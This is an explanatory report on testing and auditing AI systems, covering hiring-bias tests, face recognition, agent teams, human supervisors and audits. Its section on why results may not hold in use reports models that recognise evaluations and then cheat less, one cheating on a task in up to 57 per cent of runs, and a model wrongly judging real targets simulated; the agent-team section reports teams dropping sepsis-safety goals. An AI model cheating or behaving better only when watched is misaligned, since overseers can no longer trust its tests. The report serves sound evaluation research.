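These percentages probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. People who tried the original questions correctly answered 91 per cent of those kept for the final test, which is below the best models' scores. Nobody asked them to answer repeatedly, so there is no human baseline for repeated answers. People and models tended to find different things hard. People often made mistakes in logical deduction, which models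 almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures. This is a reason to give human supervisors the visual checks.

The questions also test a model without tools or other components. An employer would still have to measure its own system, where errors can accumulate. If each of a workflow's four steps succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole workflow succeeds only about 89 per cent of the time.

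### NIST's face recognition tests

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of how face recognition errors vary between demographic groups. The test covered 189 algorithms and 18 million images of 8 million people, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. A false negative, a failure to match two photographs of the same person, might lock someone out of her own phone. A false positive, a match between photographs of two different people, could make an innocent person a suspect in a crime.

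NIST found that most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. In comparisons of two photographs, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, emphasised that the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. The two findings are compatible because algorithms vary, so a buyer needs results for the particular one it plans to use.

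NIST has continued testing, and its *FRTE Demographics* page summarises how each algorithm's error rates vary by age, sex and race. Newer algorithms are generally more accurate, but organisations that still run old versions do not benefit. NIST also tests software that estimates people's ages from their faces. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between groups were both falling among the newest entries.

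These component tests cannot show how well a police force's cameras work, or whether its officers look for other evidence before arresting someone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors by March 2026.

### Changing only the name

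Testers can check a face recognition system's answers because they know whose face is in each photograph, but for most job applicants there is no known right answer to check a hiring tool against. Paired testing avoids this problem by comparing the tool's responses to two CVs that are identical except for a name or other marker suggesting the applicant's race or sex. If the outcomes differ, the applicants' qualifications cannot be the reason. Economists first used this method on human employers. In one field experiment at 108 large US companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names.

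Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They built four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They presented each model with one applicant at a time and asked whether to offer a telephone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

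None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their sample contains only one model from 2023, and the experiment did not vary the training. Still, an employer can learn little about a new model from a bias test of its predecessor. Employers should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and they should use their own instructions, because a model that answers in one word may behave differently when it has to score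 applicants or explain its decision.

Comparing two groups can also miss effects that apply to both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore compared CVs with names against identical CVs without them. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant lower ratings when the CV had a name, whichever racial group the name suggested. One Claude model gave well-qualified applicants higher ratings when their CVs had names. A test comparing only Black and white names could have shown no bias in either model, but an employer using either one would treat applicants unequally if it removed names from only some CVs.

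The format of a test can create an apparent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 paired comparisons with nine models and found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 when a model had to choose one of two CVs. The response format and the position of the CVs produced this ratio, which would otherwise suggest severe discrimination. For example, if a model tends to pick whichever CV it receives first, the group that comes first more often will appear to be favoured. Testers can guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders and allowing a tie.

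Removing names may not hide an applicant's background, because language models can infer it from other details in the text. Names can also affect more than one step of a system. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies hiring systems in which a model first summarises each CV, so the name could influence both the summary and the decision. It uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex, so that one unusual name cannot determine the result.

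### Working out whether a difference is chance

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs and the outcome changes with the name in 60 of them. In 40 pairs only the applicant from group A gets an interview, and in 20 only the applicant from group B does. The other 940 pairs don't show which group the tool favours. If names made no difference on average, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to favour either group.

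McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used, measures how far the split is from even. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = (20 − 1)²/60 ≈ 6.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time, so by the usual 5 per cent standard the tool favours group A. The selection rates differ by 2 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

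A 2-point difference in selection rates matters more when the tool selects few people. If it selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 480 of 1,000 from group B, the impact ratio is 0.96. If it selects 50 and 30 instead, the ratio is 0.6, far below the four-fifths threshold. The difference is 2 points in both cases, so a tester should report the selection rates as well.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 500 and 480 selections had come from two separate sets of 1,000 different CVs, a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. If the tester had compared five pairs of groups and reported only this one, the usual correction would require a probability below 1 per cent, so 1.4 per cent would not be enough. The calculation also assumes that the CV pairs are independent, but a model may respond in similar ways to all the pairs for one job posting.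 Gao and colleagues therefore checked their results by treating those pairs as a cluster.

A more basic limitation of paired testing is that it can miss bias in the system as a whole. The employment-gap rule in the hiring example treats a man and a woman with identical CVs the same, so it would pass a paired test while removing three times as many women as men from the real applicants. To catch such a rule before deployment, the tester also has to run a realistic set of applications through the system.

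### Teams of agents

The gap between parts and whole is especially large when several AI agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

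The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, which put the lowest possible average at $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

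Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the drop was about 1 point. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models' scores fell by 12 to 17 points. Testing a single agent, or the same team on a different task, therefore could not have predicted the team's result.

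Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and another AI model identified them from transcripts. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender.

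Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed one model's gap on the recommender. The experiments used only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so they cannot show how often ordinary teams fail this way. The teams' sepsis programs cost less to use, so someone who cared mainly about cost might have preferred them.

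Agents that work for different people have the further problem that they may share no goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and compared the results with those of one coordinator serving everyone. They tested up to five models in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate.

| What the users shared | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents | What helped |
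|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for software changes | Value released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book a visit that day, not offer an alternative |
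| A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | – | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

The causes, like the remedies, differed between tasks. In the computing task, agents took part less as teams grew. Two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only a tenth did in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked a later day even though they had all the information they needed. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often committed before receiving it.

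A lead agent had helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 agents, 47 per cent succeeded if only a lead could place the order, and 46 per cent succeeded with nothing changed. Without that comparison, the lead would have looked like a good remedy. When the agent had to read its messages first, 73 per cent succeeded. Employers could not always use a coordinator instead, because people from different organisations may each want an agent that represents only them.

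Groups can also fail because their members are too alike. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If every agent picks the larger service, the group completes only six jobs, but if two pick the smaller one, it can complete eight. In some groups, all the agents received the same random number to help them choose, while in others each received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service at almost the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. Measuring one agent's choices would not have revealed this difference. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) recommends testing whole populations of agents. An assessor should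 test as many agents as the organisation plans to deploy, since a system that works well with four agents may not work well with sixteen.

### Why good results may not hold in use

Even a test of the complete system can use the wrong conditions. A model may run without the safeguards its users will have, as in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model was tested with internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. Such a test can be a good way to learn what a model is capable of, but it does not measure the product most customers use. An employer could make the opposite mistake by testing its hiring tool in easier conditions than those of real use, with tidy CVs and an unhurried recruiter.

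Test questions can also leak into training data. Suppose a model would normally answer 70 per cent of a test's questions correctly, but its training data included a fifth of the questions and their answers. If it gets all of those right and 70 per cent of the rest, it will score 76 per cent without being any better at new questions. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. An employer can likewise keep some of its test cases from the vendor and replace them regularly.

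A newer difficulty is that some models recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters if a model then behaves better than it would in use. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had almost caught up with US companies' models in this ability within a few months.

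Testers can check whether a model that recognises a test also changes its behaviour by telling it about the test in only some of the runs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53 and 57 per cent. The findings come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

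UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models misbehaved less in simulations of a security incident from AISI's own tests, but more often said they were being tested. The improvement could reflect better training, recognition of the test, or both.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even if the model believed that nobody real was involved. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can hurt people.

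More realistic tests can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 UK AISI built a realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and this substantially reduced how often models raised the possibility of a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A language model used in hiring might recognise a bias test if it receives two CVs that are identical except for the names, and then treat the applicants more evenly than it would treat real ones. Testers can make that less likely by submitting the two CVs separately, among ordinary applications.

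## Experiments on people supervising AI

A hiring tool usually advises a recruiter, who is supposed to catch its mistakes, so even a thorough test of the software leaves out the person supervising it. To study this supervision, experimenters randomly assign people to receive different versions of advice with known faults, then compare their decisions. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

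### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, used this method to test whether human oversight, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires, prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in three steps. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

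The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used the applicants' sex and nationality as well as their age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" AI left out sex and nationality. They had first tried software that corrects for bias, but could not get satisfactory results protecting both characteristics at once.

In the last step, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. Personnel professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users could see this because the screen showed a grade for each characteristic,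 so "male" might carry two plus signs and "female" two minus signs. The researchers had also warned that relying on this AI could lead to discrimination.

Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gap against men, but German professionals still preferred Germans. The generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. The team's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives a weaker result on gender, with a clear bias against women only among male professionals.

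The professionals followed the two AIs to the same extent. They also rated them equally fair, despite the warning and the grades on the screen. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An auditor who asks supervisors how much they rely on a system should probably check their answers against the logs.

### How closely they followed the advice

Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Someone who follows the advice in a share s of her choices and ignores it in the rest would agree with it in s + (1 − s)/2 of them, so 55 per cent agreement corresponds to following the advice in about one-tenth of choices.

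Gaudeul and colleagues read this as algorithm aversion. The JRC has summarised the finding in two ways that sound contradictory. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) says that supervisors "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair. Both summaries are accurate, but the second could easily give readers the impression that supervisors approve everything.

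Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. The table shows the average number of sums for hiring and the average repayment on a 100-unit loan for lending.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: applicants the professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: applicants the professionals chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
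| Lending: applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The choices people made without AI were no better than picking applicants at random. This may be because guessing how many sums a stranger can do from her age and income is nearly impossible, but some people may also have clicked through the 12 pairs without much thought. Someone who did that would agree with the AI about half the time, even with no aversion to it. At least some people were paying attention, since the choices did respond to education and interview scores. But we can't tell from the 55 per cent figure alone whether people distrusted the AI or weren't paying attention to it.

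The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated too, because the team trained the models on the same applicants they were recommending and kept no separate test set. On these data, at least, the AI that discriminated also paid better. This gave supervisors a financial reason to follow it, the kind of role conflict Sterz and colleagues describe.

The task was also artificial in that nobody met an applicant and the person hired earned only €4.30. Employers therefore cannot use the experiment to estimate how much discrimination their own recruiters would let through. It does show that biased advice can change who gets chosen even when people mostly disregard it. The professionals' own preference for women must have been weak, since such a small influence reversed it, but most employers would hope their recruiters had only a weak preference.

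### When people copy the machine

An American experiment found almost the opposite. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who rejected him had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

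The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias as they liked. "Moderate" bias copied the preferences they had measured in real language models, or reversed them. "Severe" bias meant recommending candidates from one group only. The results for high-status jobs were:

| AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of participants choosing mostly white candidates |
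|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted a little when it was severe. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people were "perfectly willing to accept" the bias unless it was obvious. Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were only partly protected. Severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still moved their choices by about 45 percentage points.

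These figures probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat. The four serious candidates were equally good by design, so participants had no strong reason to refuse the advice and could use it as a tie-breaker. A real recruiter with a clear favourite would presumably be harder to sway. The researchers also discarded every screening in which someone chose the unsuitable candidate, about 15 per cent of the total. This was a sensible check on attention, but the AI never recommended that candidate, so the check also removed people who had departed from its advice.

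Still, near-ties are common in hiring. If 40 applicants could all do the job and the employer can interview only five, a recruiter who lets the tool break ties will pass on its bias without choosing anyone she thinks is worse.

### Why results point in both directions

The experiments disagree partly because their designs allow people to make different mistakes. Any departure from the advice looks like algorithm aversion when following it is always the best policy, as it was for most participants in the JRC experiment, while agreeing with wrong advice looks like automation bias. An experiment can measure both only if it includes good and bad advice and counts the responses to each separately.

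*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which tendency will dominate, and reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. Wilson and colleagues gave people about a minute per serious candidate. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), having to answer to other people and having a lighter mental load both reduce over-reliance. An employer could lighten the load by giving each recruiter fewer files, but would then need to hire more recruiters.

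People may also follow advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already think. For evidence of this "selective adherence", Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on public-sector decisions, and work by Selten and colleagues on officials who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. This bias is hard to detect from a supervisor's override rate, because someone who rejects a fifth of the system's outputs may seem to be checking them properly and still accept every output that fits a stereotype.

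The JRC's data only partly support the idea. The generic AI, which favoured men, influenced male professionals more than female ones. But its preference for Germans seems to have influenced Italian professionals more than German ones, although the full report also states the reverse. People did not act on their stated preferences more strongly with an AI than when they worked alone. This is mildly reassuring, because some researchers had feared that even an unbiased AI would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

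*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. It concludes that the two biases may need different remedies.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Human supervision of AI is easier to test in medicine than in hiring, because a prepared case has a correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20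 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Expertise helped, but the participants were specialists doing their normal work, and even the best group was misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered a good deal. They resemble the trial period in which an organisation decides to trust its new system.

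The same problem arises with language models, whose advice is more fluent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20).

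The average understates the effect of the planted errors. If the whole loss fell on the three cases that contained them, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it is. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether a tool helps overall without knowing how often the tool is wrong on the hospital's own patients.

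### The better of the two

Even if AI improves people's decisions on average, the AI might have done better on its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

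People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If results follow a bell curve, the average result from a person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of results from people alone, but only about 41 per cent of results from the better of the two alone.

The overall average hides a split that matters more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving it alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows the pattern neatly, because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in two different tasks:

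| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That seems right, and it recalls Bainbridge's "impossible task". It is a problem for the many employers who buy a tool because they think it is better than their staff.

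The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation is free to do. If the law forbids it to decide automatically, the fair benchmark is people working unaided. The pooled experiments mostly measured accuracy and similar outcomes, so they provide little evidence on whether having a person present makes a process more acceptable to those it affects. Their results also varied enormously, almost entirely because of real differences between studies rather than chance, and the type of task explained only some of this variation. Results tended to be poor when the task was choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is mostly what supervision involves. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain too uncertain to rely on (g = 0.19).

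A later trial fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to the model made little difference to the doctors' scores even though the model by itself scored 16 points above the unaided doctors. Doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, which was not a significant difference either.

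People and machines can work together much better when neither has to judge the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of several people and several models were more accurate than people alone or models alone, because people and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. But these groups need several doctors per case, which few hospitals could afford for any but the hardest cases.

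A cheaper option is to let the AI handle the parts of the work it does best and give the rest to people, an idea related to sending supervisors only the doubtful cases. There is very little evidence on this approach, though it seems sensible. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected had tried a fixed division, and the interval around their average gain (g = 0.22) ran from a clear loss to a large benefit.

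### Remedies that experimenters have tried

In the pooled experiments, explanations made no significant difference on average, even though seeing the AI's reasoning should help a supervisor notice when it is bad. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either. The JRC's professionals also had explanations, in the form of on-screen grades showing exactly how much an applicant's sex had counted, but they still thought the generic AI was as fair as the other AI.

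The form of an explanation may matter more than its presence. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis by itself. The list did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working alone.

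Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors judge whether the model is right, but their figures on wrong diagnoses make this less clear. Radiologists accepted about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only the bare diagnosis (25 to 31 per cent). Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses accepted 63 to 80 per cent, perhaps because five named options make it hard to think of a sixth. Compared with a bare diagnosis, reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading doctors to accept correct advice. The advice was also slightly better, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it did not. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical correction for this difference, but was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right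 or wrong.

The step-by-step answers also took longer to read. They averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare answers, which adds about half a minute per case at 240 words a minute. A radiologist may find that worthwhile, but the recruiter with 18 seconds per applicant would not have time to finish the explanation and would still need to read the CV.

A simpler signal might suit her better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the drop in scores that planted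 errors caused in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different models, so the comparison is only rough.

Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, so the doctors got a second opinion as well as a general reminder. The trial cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the errors were planted. A checking model will often catch a mistake that a researcher inserted, but it may share a mistake that another model makes naturally, as happened in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. If the light is green for a shared error, the supervisor could be worse off than with no light.

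Asking supervisors to decide before they see the AI's advice makes good advice less useful, a drawback that advocates of this approach tend to overlook. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. Doctors who have already made up their minds are less influenced by advice, whether it is right or wrong. Deciding first should therefore suit systems that are often wrong, but lose much of the benefit of good ones. Supervisors also have to do the whole job themselves before reviewing the system's answer, so buying the system can't be justified by time savings.

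The evidence on training is mixed. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors. The military group's better calibration is encouraging, but its members were not randomly assigned to the academy, and they differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

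Wilson and colleagues tried a far shorter intervention, in which some participants took an implicit association test before screening any CVs. The test is a five-minute sorting task that measures unconscious links between race and status. Their preferences became less stereotyped by about 13 percentage points, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

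Professionals interviewed by the JRC complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and the EU Policy Lab recommends giving supervisors data on their own performance and biases. The JRC did not test whether such feedback helps. Practice with feedback did help in visual search, but a recruiter could get reliable feedback only on practice files with known faults, such as a CV that the parser has misread.

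### Stakes, fatigue and employers

Random assignment gives strong evidence that advice changes decisions, but these trials are a weak basis for predicting how often supervisors will fail at work, because the experimenters chose how often the machine was wrong. Half of the recommendations in the medical trials contained planted errors, as did 30 per cent of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. A deployed system would be wrong much less often, and if the effect found in visual search carries over, people would then miss a larger share of its errors. But nobody in these trials could harm a patient, and a doctor with a real patient might check more carefully.

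The sessions were also short. Participants made 12 choices in the JRC experiment and screened four sets of CVs in the American one, and the Pakistani doctors worked for 75 minutes. These experiments therefore did not test how people supervise AI many hours into a shift, or after years of seeing the same system perform well. Most medical experiments also use written cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by giving doctors suggestions while they were talking to a simulated patient, and it also found a sign of over-reliance.

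Organisational pressure is perhaps the largest omission, since participants in an online experiment have no manager and no colleagues waiting for their work. When the JRC interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards, they said they represented their employer's perspective, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer rules on when to override an AI. Their supervision might therefore be much worse than the experiment measured if their employer's guidelines rewarded speed, and might be better if the guidelines told them to look for bias.

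Evidence from real settings is sometimes more favourable. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed a working recruitment platform and found that lists compiled by human recruiters were fairer by gender than those from the AI alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the jobs or the recruiters could explain part of the result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. The researchers found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments.

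In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) argues, as Green does, that organisations should use human monitors only where someone has shown them to be effective for the case in question. An employer that already tests its recruiters on cases with known answers could turn the test into an experiment. For a month, it could randomly assign half of them to a screen that flags missing dates and keep the rest on the usual screen, all with their normal workload and manager. Timing both groups would also show how much time the flags add or save.

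## Audits of results from deployed systems

An auditor of a deployed system has to find out how often it is wrong by comparing its outputs with what happened to the people it assessed, whereas researchers running experiments on human supervisors set the error rate themselves. Because these audits use real cases, they can catch faults that no tester thought of, but by then the faults have usually affected people.

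### Predicting the wrong thing

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such program that affected millions of patients. They found that among patients with the same risk score from the software, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

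The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. But they spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses because access to care was unequal. Suppose treating a set of illnesses costs $10,000 a year for white patients and $7,000 for equally ill Black patients, who get fewer appointments. If everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 gets extra help, a model that predicts cost perfectly will select the white patients and leave out the Black ones.

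An auditor who compared this model's predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong. Its scores are also calibrated for both groups, and training it on more varied patients would only improve its cost predictions. To find the fault, an auditor has to compare the scores with something the model does not predict, such as illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The estimate does not show how many health systems have made this correction.

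In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case to argue that most audits start too late. If an institution has already set the objective, an audit may certify an unequal policy and give it technical authority, which they call bias laundering. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

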